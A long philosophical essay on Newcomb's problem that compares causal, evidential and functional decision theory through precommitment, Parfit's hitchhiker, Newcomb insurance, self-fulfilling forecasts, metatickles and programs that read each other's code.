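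The LessWrong discussion *how counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* offers a more promising reply, that logical counterfactuals make sense only for reasoners with limited resources. An agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know which of the two outputs it will produce, so it can ask what each would indicate about the predictor. But this is close to replacing the "do" in the formula with an ordinary conditional probability, which would give an evidential version of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that version but set it aside because they lack a definition of probabilities conditional on false logical statements. The reply also leaves an agent that is certain of its own output with nothing to reason about. The same discussion concedes that hardly any aspect of limited reasoning has a satisfactory theory yet.

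One might also reply that everyone has this problem. In *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a robot delivers a pizza by a slow route and then claims in court that the short route would have been slower still. Nobody can check this claim against reality, because the robot didn't take the short route, and if it is deterministic, it couldn't have. So even everyday claims about what a machine should have done involve impossible assumptions.

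However, I don't think this puts CDT and FDT in the same position. To judge the delivery robot, we only need to imagine its wheels turning the other way and work out how long the journey would take. CDT requires only this kind of imagining, but FDT also requires us to decide what all the other robots running the same software would have done.

If two runs of one program receive identical inputs, their outputs will match, and an FDT agent hardly needs a general theory to treat them as changing together. Two people who reason in broadly similar ways are a harder case, because they are not running the same program. FDT does not settle whether they should cooperate until somebody explains how much of the other person's choice should change when one imagines changing one's own.

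## Precommitting to one box or two

A CDT agent takes both boxes, but it would bind itself to take only one if it could do so before the prediction was made. The same formula gives these different recommendations because the agent can affect the prediction only before it is made.

Suppose that a predictor with accuracy R = 0.9 examines the agent at noon and then fills the boxes. At eleven the agent learns about the game and can bind itself to leave the $1,000 behind. If it does nothing, it knows that it will take both boxes, so it expects $101,000. If it binds itself, the predictor will probably notice, and the agent expects $900,000. Binding itself at eleven would help cause the million to be in the opaque box, so CDT recommends paying up to $799,000 to do so. At one o'clock the same binding can no longer affect the opaque box and would only lose the agent $1,000. A CDT agent would then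 refuse the binding even if it were free, and one that had bound itself at eleven would pay up to $1,000 to undo the commitment.

With M for the opaque prize and K for the visible one, early binding is worth

(2R − 1) × M − K

which is positive above the same accuracy, 0.5005 with the usual prizes, at which EDT starts to recommend one box. Before the forecast, then, the two theories agree.

The formula assumes that the predictor detects a binding as reliably as it detects anything else about the agent. For a CDT agent, the value of a binding depends on how much it raises the probability of a full box. If that increase is d, the binding is worth d × M − K, so with the usual prizes it is worthwhile only if d exceeds 0.001. A predictor with excellent statistics on birthplaces and school grades might still give d = 0, because signing a contract changes neither. In that case, an agent that binds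 itself to take one box loses $1,000, however early it does so.

### Devices, dispositions and resolutions

People use "precommitment" for several different things, and a predictor will not treat them alike.

An external commitment device is the most dependable because it changes the payoffs. For example, the agent might sign a contract to pay a friend $5,000 if it touches the transparent box. Taking both boxes then leaves it $4,000 worse off than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds, so even CDT recommends taking one box at the time of choice. Whether the agent gets the million depends on whether the predictor knows about the contract.

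An agent with a settled disposition has changed itself so that it will take one box without redoing the calculation. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, compares such an agent to an automaton carrying out an earlier plan. He thinks that nobody can rationally *decide* to take one box, but that a rational agent might end up taking one because it stopped deciding some time ago. A predictor who studies character could detect this disposition. It lasts only as long as the agent doesn't reconsider, and ordinary commitments seldom prevent that, since keeping a promise is still a choice, as Carlsmith (2021) remarks in *Can you control the past?*

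A resolution that the agent can revise is the weakest of these commitments. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) describes a player who sincerely convinces herself that she will take one box. When she reaches the boxes, she reasons that the predictor must have been convinced too, and takes both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time will have predicted this. Her resolution would work only against a predictor who took sincere intentions at face value. Against that predictor, she would leave with $1,001,000, more than any other kind of commitment would earn her.

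Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, explains why resolving to carry out one's plan is no substitute for a binding device. He treats binding as an extra option, an act that leads directly to the outcome some plan would have produced. Resolve does nothing for an agent who always follows CDT. If the agent plans what CDT will recommend at each step, it would have done the same without resolve. If it plans anything else, it can't carry out the plan without departing from CDT.

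### What a CDT agent would put in its own place

An agent that can rewrite its own program could settle its behaviour in all future games at once. Rationalists call the theory it would adopt "Son-of-CDT". One commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines two firm believers in CDT who realise they should precommit for the whole class of such problems. They work out the details and arrive at something much like MIRI's theories without doubting CDT.

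Another commenter, dxu, replied that they would not go that far. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday and on Friday plays two games, each against a different infallible predictor. One predictor scanned it on Monday and the other on Wednesday. The rewriting can influence Wednesday's scan but not Monday's, so a CDT agent will write a program that takes both boxes against the Monday predictor and one box against the Wednesday predictor. If the Monday predictor foresaw the rewriting, the agent wins $1,000 in that game and $1,000,000 in the other, for a total of $1,001,000.

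Provided that both predictors modelled its decision procedure, an FDT agent takes one box in both games, regardless of when it was scanned, and wins $2,000,000 in total. The CDT agent starts to behave like an FDT agent only towards predictors who have not yet scanned it, so it does not fully become one.

dxu takes this to mean that a CDT agent can never fully repair itself. A causal theorist would answer that nothing needs repair, because by Tuesday Monday's box is already either full or empty, and a program that left $1,000 beside it would waste money. The two sides disagree about Tuesday's programming for the same reason they disagree about Friday's choice, so self-modification doesn't settle the dispute.

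Meacham uses a more extreme case, in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. Even an agent with unlimited power to bind itself would then be too late to affect whether it gets the million. If it follows CDT, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Some philosophers have used binding to defend standard decision theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described a puzzle where Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her better off, so she takes them all and ends at −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple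 and stay in Eden. They concluded that her trouble comes from being unable to bind herself, not from a flaw in the theory. Meacham generalises this as the Binding Principle, which holds that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer it.

The Binding Principle favours EDT. In a case from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. A CDT agent ignores the prediction and backs the Yankees, making about $7 over the series. If an EDT agent is told she will win, she prefers to win $2, and if she is told she will lose, she prefers to lose only $1. Either way she backs the Red Sox, and she loses about $7 over the series. She would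 have committed to the Yankees before hearing any predictions if she could have bound herself, so the principle excuses her losses, but it can't excuse those of the CDT agent whose predictor acted before she was born.

Meacham nevertheless rejects the Binding Principle, arguing that it has the same faults as an older attempt to excuse theories by appealing to randomised choices. Without the principle, the baseball case counts against EDT just as the box game counts against CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, goes further and claims that for almost any two theories, there are cases where each does better on average than the other.

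### Parfit's hitchhiker

Some predictors are people who are good at judging character. In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller without money is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if she believes he will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She can't enforce payment, but she is very good at judging whether people mean what they say.

Suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and that the driver is right 99% of the time. Then, counting death in the desert as zero:

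A traveller who will pay expects 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010.

A traveller who won't pay expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

In the desert, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,010 for a device that bound him to visit the cash machine, because the driver hasn't judged him yet and the device would help cause his rescue. Once he is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and brings him nothing, so CDT recommends walking away. EDT does too, because he already knows he is safe and paying would tell him nothing new. FDT recommends paying. A CDT agent without the device can foresee in the desert that he won't pay, and the driver can probably see it in his face.

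Paying seems to break the rule that one should never choose what one knows for certain to be the worse outcome. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that a traveller who has really committed himself makes no choice in the city, and so breaks no rule. Carlsmith agreed, as long as the commitment literally removes the choice, but the case remains difficult if the traveller could still walk away.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that this traveller has good reason to pay. His example, adapted from Hume, is about two farmers. My crops ripen next week and yours in two weeks, and we would both do better to harvest together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. I don't care about you, and I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, where nobody will hear whether I helped you. I am also a poor liar, and you are a good judge of sincerity.

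Gauthier argues that I do best if I can sincerely assure you that I will help. But I can't sincerely assure you that I will do something if I expect to have sufficient reason not to do it. If I always have most reason to do what will make my life go best from then on, I will have sufficient reason not to help, and I know this now. So I can't give the assurance, you stay at home, and I harvest alone. Reasoning in this way defeats its own aim. Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by everything that results from having them, including the opportunities they open up. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, even when another act would benefit me more at the time.

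One should keep a promise if honouring it leaves one better off than giving no assurance would have, so not every promise must be kept. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier thinks he may break that promise. But a buyer who offers $100 for something that the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100. The traveller easily meets the test, since he is alive and $1,000 poorer. He should still pay if he rashly offered $5,000 to a driver who would have taken $1,000.

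The usual objection, which Gauthier links to Parfit, is that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Becoming someone who returns favours is beneficial, but returning a particular favour can still be a mistake. The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* sides with Parfit. Carlsmith gives the example of a superintelligence that pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. Acquiring the belief might be worth it, but the belief would still be false.

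Gauthier anticipates this comparison and rejects it. A belief is judged by whether it is true, whatever our reasons for wanting to hold it. He sees no comparable standard for an act, apart from the agent's aim and the ways of deliberating that serve it. This is a real difference, but Gauthier admits that it doesn't refute the objector. He finds no contradiction in the view that rational deliberation sometimes defeats its own purpose, and claims only that it does so less on his account. The traveller gets home on either account, provided that he believes in the desert that he will have reason to pay.

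Gauthier's test also hardly applies to the standard two-box game. It restricts people who have given an assurance, and someone who first hears of the boxes after the forecast has not given one.

### Whether the choice came before the forecast

Wolfgang Spohn tries to close this gap by placing the decision earlier. On his view, a rational person is in effect already committed to one box when the predictor examines her, even if she has never heard of the game. That commitment causes both the forecast and the later act, so a causal theorist can recommend it. Viger and colleagues quote Spohn's own doubt about being "decided all along without ever having reflected on the matter", which he admits sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

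Viger and colleagues offer a repair by treating a decision as a process that begins before the examination and ends when the player takes the boxes. They compare it to a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, even though the ball has already left the club, because a golfer can't perform the first half of a good swing without it. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that the ball will already have gone well or badly, and so plan to stop swinging the moment after she hits it. She will hit one bad shot after another, and in their view the two-boxer makes the same mistake.

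They also accept a limit on their argument. If a contestant falls ill after the examination and an unexamined friend takes her place, the friend should take both boxes, because nothing in the friend's mind influenced the forecast.

Neal answers that the views of Spohn and of Viger and colleagues conflict with common sense, which holds that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. A player who has ample time with the boxes may read a new argument before choosing and change her mind. Viger and colleagues reply that the predictor would have foreseen that too. Perhaps so, but she still changes her mind only after reading the argument, even if the predictor foresaw it.

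The golf comparison also supports less than they want. The injured golfer spoils her stroke by planning, before she hits the ball, to stop her swing afterward. CDT would recommend against such a plan, just as it would recommend that a player bind herself before the examination. If she swings normally and stops only because her shoulder suddenly hurts once the ball is in the air, the shot is unharmed.

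Viger and colleagues add that a rational person's choices must cohere with the rest of her mind, so a committed one-boxer who switched at the last second would be acting irrationally. But a lifelong two-boxer who takes both boxes is acting coherently. To show that she is irrational, they have to rely on the fact that she leaves with less money, and causal theorists already have an answer to that.

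### Newcomb's Revenge

Spohn's position suggests becoming a one-boxer now, in case a predictor is already watching. Schwarz argues that this is less safe than it looks. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one, but a demon has worked out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She has put $1 million in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if it would take only one.

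Everybody should take both boxes in the Revenge, and Schwarz assumes that everybody does. Those who would two-box in the ordinary game leave with $1,001,000, and those who would one-box in it leave with $1,000. An agent can't avoid the smaller payout by resolving to take one box in the ordinary game and both in the Revenge, because the demon punishes resolving to one-box in the ordinary game.

Whether to become a one-boxer in advance therefore depends on which game is more likely. Let a be the probability of meeting the ordinary game and b the probability of meeting the Revenge, with infallible predictors in both. A one-boxing disposition is better when

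a × $1,000,000 + b × $1,000 > a × $1,000 + b × $1,001,000

which simplifies to a > 1.001 × b. Schwarz finds neither game more far-fetched than the other, so he thinks we can't say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world. The same goes for a disposition to take both boxes.

Supporters of FDT may reply that the Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because it pays people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks the two games are completely analogous, since each demon rewards people for a disposition. He seems to understate the difference, because the ordinary predictor responds only to the agent's choice in the current problem. The reply may excuse FDT for losing in the Revenge, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to bind herself, because she still doesn't get the million.

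A better reply, from a commenter on Schwarz's post, is that people constantly decide whether to trust us by judging our characters, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. On this view a is much larger than b, and people do better if they are the kind who leave the $1,000. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other. A person who values keeping her word may lose nothing by keeping it, in which case CDT also recommends keeping it. So everyday trust gives people a good reason to be trustworthy, but it is much weaker evidence that they should leave the $1,000 when they face a predictor they will never meet again.

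### Newcomb insurance

Binding appeals to CDT agents because they can foresee disagreeing with their later selves. Arif Ahmed devised a game in which this seems to happen even though the agent learns nothing between its two choices. In Newcomb insurance, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on the forecast. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Combining the two choices gives four plans:

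| Plan | Forecast was one box | Forecast was both boxes | Average at R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 | $105 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 | −$5 |

At R = 0.9, betting "right" is worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15 on average, and betting "wrong" loses $15 on average. A CDT agent will therefore bet "right" whichever boxes it took. In the earlier choice of boxes, taking one box is worth 200p − 75 dollars and taking both is worth $25, where p is the probability that the predictor forecast one box. The agent therefore takes one box if p is above one half and both boxes if it is below.

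Whether the agent takes one box or both, it follows a plan that another plan beats by $50 whatever the forecast was. "One box, bet right" loses to "both boxes, bet wrong", and "both boxes, bet right" loses to "one box, bet wrong". Yet the standard argument for two-boxing is that one should not choose something when an alternative would certainly have paid more. Ahmed concludes that if CDT agents can break this rule over two choices, they have no grounds for enforcing it over one. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, he extends the argument to sequences of choices in which CDT leads to a guaranteed loss.

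Schwarz defends CDT in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* by arguing that an agent choosing boxes doesn't yet control its bet, and should treat its later self much as it would treat another person. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have achieved that alone. Similarly, an agent who took one box and bet "right" may wish that it had taken both and bet "wrong". But if it had taken both boxes, it would still have bet "right" and ended up with $25, so no single choice would have gained it the extra $50.

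This defence is consistent, and it preserves the argument for two-boxing, because in the ordinary game one act does secure the extra $1,000. But most people expect a rational agent with fixed desires and no new information to be able to plan both choices together and then carry out the plan, and Schwarz accepts that a CDT agent sometimes can't.

Planning both choices at once doesn't help either. CDT rules out both plans that bet "right", but can't settle between the other two. If the agent leans towards "both boxes, bet wrong", it should expect that the predictor foresaw two-boxing, which makes "one box, bet wrong" look better. If it then leans towards that plan, it should expect that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, which makes the first plan look better again. Neal argues that an agent who keeps switching like this is in effect choosing at random, so no ordinary statistical predictor could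 forecast its choice well enough to run the game. A predictor that simulated the agent's thoughts might succeed, but the agent would then have to consider that it might be the simulation. Neal calculates that in that case CDT would recommend taking one box and betting "right", as EDT does.

EDT recommends that plan from the start, because it has the highest average, and continues to recommend it at both stages. Ahmed accepts that an EDT agent could also have made $50 more whatever the forecast was. He uses the game to counter an objection to one-boxing, so he only needs CDT agents to be open to the same objection.

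A CDT agent that could bind itself before the forecast would avoid this problem. Its plan would help determine the prediction, so the averages in the right-hand column would apply, and it would commit to taking one box and betting that the predictor is right. If it could bind itself just after the forecast instead, it would count switching from that plan to "both boxes, bet wrong" as a certain gain of $50, even though agents who switch average −$5 and those who keep the original plan average $105.

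## When the agent can work out what was predicted

The evidential argument for taking one box works only while the agent doesn't know what the predictor forecast. The graduate student in Viger and colleagues' story can work out the forecast from what she knows about other philosophy students. Neal uses a predictor that sorts players into groups to show more exactly how this happens.

Suppose 80% of players belong to group A, in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to group B, in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in group B and for a random 13.9% of group A. It then correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

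A player who doesn't know her group can apply the 77% to herself, and EDT values one box at $770,000 and both at $231,000. But a player who knows that she is in group A, and knows the predictor's method, can work out that her opaque box is full with probability 0.139 whatever she does:

V(one box) = 0.139 × $1,000,000 = $139,000

V(both boxes) = 0.139 × $1,001,000 + 0.861 × $1,000 = $140,000

EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. The predictor is as accurate as before, but her choice no longer gives her any evidence about what is in her own box.

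Knowing her group would not be enough to work out the prediction if the player had no idea how its members usually choose. Her own choice would then be a sample of one from the group, and so would be evidence about what the predictor expects of people like her. Neal considers a case with a 70% accurate predictor and two groups about which the player knows nothing except their sizes. If the groups are equally large, she should be 70% sure that the forecast matches her choice. If they contain 80% and 20% of players, she should be 71.7% sure in the larger group and 63.1% sure in the smaller. EDT recommends taking one box in all these cases.

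Such ignorance is realistic. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who assumed when he first heard of Newcomb's problem that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so that a predictor could be right 90% of the time by always predicting that choice. Anyone who believes this thinks the opaque box is empty, and so has no evidential reason to take it alone.

Neal also changes the story so that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has never heard what other philosophy students think. Her choice may then be evidence of what they do, and so of the forecast. This evidence is weaker if she thinks her background makes her unlike the other students, since the oracle's record comes from them.

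### Transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see what they contain. Whatever it sees, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, and neither act is evidence of anything the agent doesn't already know. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend taking both boxes, and Neal reports that supporters of both theories widely accept this. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a similar game in which the player opens the opaque box and takes whatever is inside before deciding whether to take the $1,000 too.

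FDT disagrees. Neal cites Yudkowsky and Soares as people who would still take only one box. To see why, suppose that the predictor fills the box if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing a full box*. With 99% accuracy, an agent who would leave it expects

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

because if it finds the box empty after all, it can take the $1,000 without affecting the forecast. An agent who would take both expects $11,000. Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position once he reaches the city, because he can see that the driver's forecast was favourable.

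One-boxing is harder to accept when the box is transparent than when it is opaque, because the agent can see all the money and has no uncertainty left. To compare its two possible outputs, an FDT agent has to suppose that if it took both boxes, the million in front of it would probably not be there. Supporters can correctly answer that agents who take both boxes hardly ever see a full one. But an agent looking at a full box already knows that either it is an exception or it is about to leave $1,000 behind.

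The exact rule for filling the box also matters more here than in the standard game. Suppose that the predictor has to forecast what the agent will actually do, and not what it would do on seeing a full box. The agent can respond to what it sees in four ways:

| Policy | If it sees a full box | If it sees an empty box | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | Takes one, $1,000,000 | Takes one, $0 | "One box" only |
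| Always both | Takes both, $1,001,000 | Takes both, $1,000 | "Both boxes" only |
| Conformist | Takes one, $1,000,000 | Takes both, $1,000 | Either |
| Contrarian | Takes both, $1,001,000 | Takes one, $0 | Neither |

No predictor can forecast the contrarian's choice correctly, however well it understands the contrarian, because revealing either forecast makes it false. If the predictor forecasts one box, the contrarian sees the million and takes both. If it forecasts both, the contrarian sees an empty box and takes only that one. Any forecast about the conformist comes true, so the predictor needs no skill. Neal concludes that transparent-box scenarios are "not entirely coherent", because the forecast helps cause the choice.

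The earlier rule avoids the paradox because the predictor only has to predict what the contrarian would do on seeing a full box. It can correctly predict that he would take both boxes, so it leaves that box empty and he gets nothing.

### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

Economists faced the contrarian's problem long before Newcomb devised his problem. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so change what it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and independently Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast can exist even if everyone reacts to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a short account of the result. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't influence events, from public ones.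 In these terms, the predictor's forecast is private when the box is opaque and public when it is transparent.

Let x be the published forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the outcome that follows when people have heard it. The forecast comes true if

f(x) = x

Such an x is called a fixed point. The theorem is that at least one exists if f is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the outcome. Simon argues this using a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve for f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because f is continuous, the curve has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point is a fixed point.

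Take an election in which a candidate would win 60% of the vote if there were no polls, or if a poll put her at 50%. Some voters favour the underdog, so each point by which her published forecast exceeds 50% costs her a quarter of a point. Then

f(x) = 0.60 − 0.25 × (x − 0.50)

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, the candidate will win only 57.5%, so the forecast will be wrong. A forecast of 58% will be correct, since f(0.58) = 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58.

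No forecast comes true if we replace the voters with one contrarian, who takes both boxes when the published probability that he will take one is 50% or more, and otherwise takes one. His actual probability of taking one box, f(x), is then 0 for any forecast of 50% or more and 1 for any lower forecast, so the curve jumps over the diagonal at 50% without touching it. A forecast of 50% would be correct if he responded to it by tossing a fair coin.

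A crowd of contrarians can be easier to forecast than a single one, because the share who take one box can change smoothly with the forecast even though each person makes a yes-or-no choice. If each contrarian takes one box only when the forecast share of one-boxers, x, is below their own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then the actual share is 1 − x. A forecast that half will take one box is therefore correct.

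A Newcomb predictor has to publish its own accuracy even when the boxes are opaque. Neal points out that the stated accuracy may change how players choose, and so how accurate the predictor can be. Players told that it is right 70% of the time might choose in ways that limit its accuracy to 65%, players told 65% might limit it to 60%, and so on down to 50%. Neal thinks this is unlikely, because there is little reason to expect players to become less predictable as the stated accuracy falls. But a predictor would still have to search for a figure that remains true once players have heard it.

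Finding a fixed point can be much harder than proving that there is one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function f, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the election example, if voters react only half as strongly as the pollster thinks, a published 58% will produce 59%, and the correct forecast is about 58.9%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

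There may also be several fixed points. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, then forecasting a run causes one and forecasting calm prevents one. In Palacio-Vera's model, a correct public prediction can exist for such a group even when no correct private one exists. If there are many hermits and people revise their expectations after mistakes, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even for a forecaster who doesn't know how many people will believe it.

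A forecaster who can influence events may not want to publish the fixed point, even if rewarded for accuracy. Suppose that a bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8p after a forecaster announces that the probability is p. The only fixed point is p = 0.5. If the forecaster's penalty is the squared error, announcing 50% gives an expected penalty of 0.25. Announcing 0% reduces the real risk to 10% and the expected penalty to 0.10, although the forecaster knows that the announcement is false. Squared error is a "strictly proper" scoring rule, meaning that honesty minimises the expected penalty if the forecast can't affect the outcome. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that here the forecaster gains not only by being accurate but also by making the outcome easier to predict.

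*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes a remedy. The forecaster treats the response to its previous forecast as fixed, picks the best forecast for that response, and repeats. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 0% moves to 10%, then to 18%, and approaches 50%, which is an honest forecast, without choosing among outcomes for its own benefit. With the contrarian, the same procedure would never converge, because each forecast would push the next one to the opposite extreme.

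By randomising, a forecaster can make calibrated forecasts even for the contrarian, which roughly means that the forecasts match the outcomes on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that such forecasts can always be found efficiently, however abruptly people respond. For example, the forecaster could announce 49% or 51% with equal probability. The contrarian takes one box after hearing 49% and both after hearing 51%, so he takes one box half the time, and the average forecast is also 50%. Any test that treats 49% and 51% as nearly the same will show little error. But these forecasts don't help predict what he will do on a given occasion, and Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Newcomb's problem requires each forecast to match the choice it predicts, which is a much stronger condition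 than calibration.

### Noticing one's own leanings

Even if the forecast is secret, an agent who examines its own mind may find some of the evidence that the predictor used. This is the idea behind the tickle defence of EDT, in which a smoker's urge to smoke already reveals the lesion. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives a version for the two boxes in which you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you notice whether the tickle is there, your choice gives you no more information about the million, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

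Nobody has such a finger, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something similar. Whatever the predictor detected must influence the agent's choice, and in a rational agent it can do so only through beliefs and desires. An agent who knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has the evidence that its choice would provide. Eells called this knowledge a "metatickle". If T stands for it, then

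P(box full | act, T) = P(box full | T)

and T "screens off" the box from the act. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a common cause. He held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, and that by then they know nearly as much as the act itself could tell them.

Neal objects that the predictor might have detected which decision rule the agent uses. He imagines a world where everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, though smokers get it more often. If everyone has the same beliefs and desires, the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer must make people reason differently, perhaps by making them follow CDT. The agent then has no urge to notice before deciding. Eells had already argued that in such cases a common cause can't affect which rule a *rational* person uses.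 Neal answers that careful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so many of them must be using the wrong rule while believing themselves rational.

Eells and Jeffrey also said little about how an agent comes to know its final beliefs and desires. Brian Skyrms tried to fill this gap by treating deliberation as a process in time. His agent has a probability that it will end up taking both boxes, and keeps adjusting it towards whichever act EDT currently favours. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one box as long as

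P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes) > 0.001

Skyrms assumed that this gap shrinks to nothing as the agent becomes certain of either choice. The result was not what Eells wanted. Suppose the gap is 0.8 when the agent is undecided, as it would be with a 90% accurate predictor. The agent leans towards one box, and the gap shrinks as it grows more confident. When the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and the agent starts to lean back towards both. If the gap is 3.2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the probability of taking both, the agent settles at q = 0.0003. It is almost sure that it will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that starts out almost certain of taking both boxes ends up certain of it.

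Huttegger changes one assumption, so that the gap shrinks as deliberation goes on, whether or not the agent is becoming certain of anything. If the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection, EDT still favours one box after nine rounds, when the gap is about 0.0016, but favours both after the tenth, when it is below 0.0008. The agent may lean towards one box for a long time, but it eventually changes direction and becomes certain that it will take both. Huttegger argues that Skyrms's agent stops deliberating too soon, because two acts can look equally good while the agent can still learn something from thinking about them.

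If deliberation does remove the gap, it would reconcile EDT with CDT in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis objected that it does so only for agents with full self-knowledge, and that a decision theory should also advise people who can't tell exactly what they want. Huttegger replies that CDT makes heavy demands too, and that it is fair to compare the best versions of both theories. But he accepts that the gap may remain if the agent believes the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. Such an agent doesn't act with what he calls "integrity", because it thinks hidden factors influence its choice.

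The standard problem seems to describe such an agent. An agent whose self-knowledge removes the gap no longer meets Neal's condition that nothing it knows about itself should change the predictor's accuracy. The tickle defence is therefore better as an account of when Newcomb's problem can arise than as advice to someone who faces it.

It also fails to reconcile the theories in some other games where the agent's choice is predicted. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) applies Huttegger's model to a traveller, Tereza, who learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Death has forecast whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will wait for her there. Staying in Damascus is worth 10 to her if Death is in Aleppo and 0 if he is in Damascus. Fleeing to Aleppo costs 1, so it is worth 9 if Death is in Damascus and −1 if he is in Aleppo. Whichever city Tereza settles on, she wishes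 she had picked the other, so she would like to do the opposite of what Death forecast.

If the forecast is 99% accurate, EDT recommends staying, since she will probably die either way and can save the fare. A CDT agent keeps changing its mind. On one account of causal deliberation, due to James Joyce, it comes to rest at a probability of fleeing of about 0.449. (Khan prints 0.474, but that doesn't fit the stated payoffs.) Huttegger's model doesn't bring the EDT agent to that point. EDT favours staying when

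P(Death in Aleppo | stay) + P(Death in Aleppo | flee) > 0.9

In Newcomb's problem the recommendation depends on the *difference* between two such probabilities, which deliberation reduces to zero, but here it depends on their *sum*. If deliberation moves the two probabilities towards their average, as Khan thinks most plausible, their sum never changes. Tereza's probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so she will decide to stay however long she thinks. If the sum had started below 0.9, she would have decided to flee. Other ways of adjusting the probabilities could lead her to the causal answer, but only if the two processes happened to run at exactly the right speeds.

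### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program can sometimes learn the forecast by running the predictor. In the rationalists' problem "agent simulates predictor", the opaque box stays closed, but the agent has the predictor's source code and far more computing power than the predictor. The agent's advantage turns out to be expensive:

1. The agent runs the predictor's code and learns the forecast.
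2. Whatever the forecast is, taking both boxes now pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can read the agent's code and see that steps 1 and 2 will happen.
4. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

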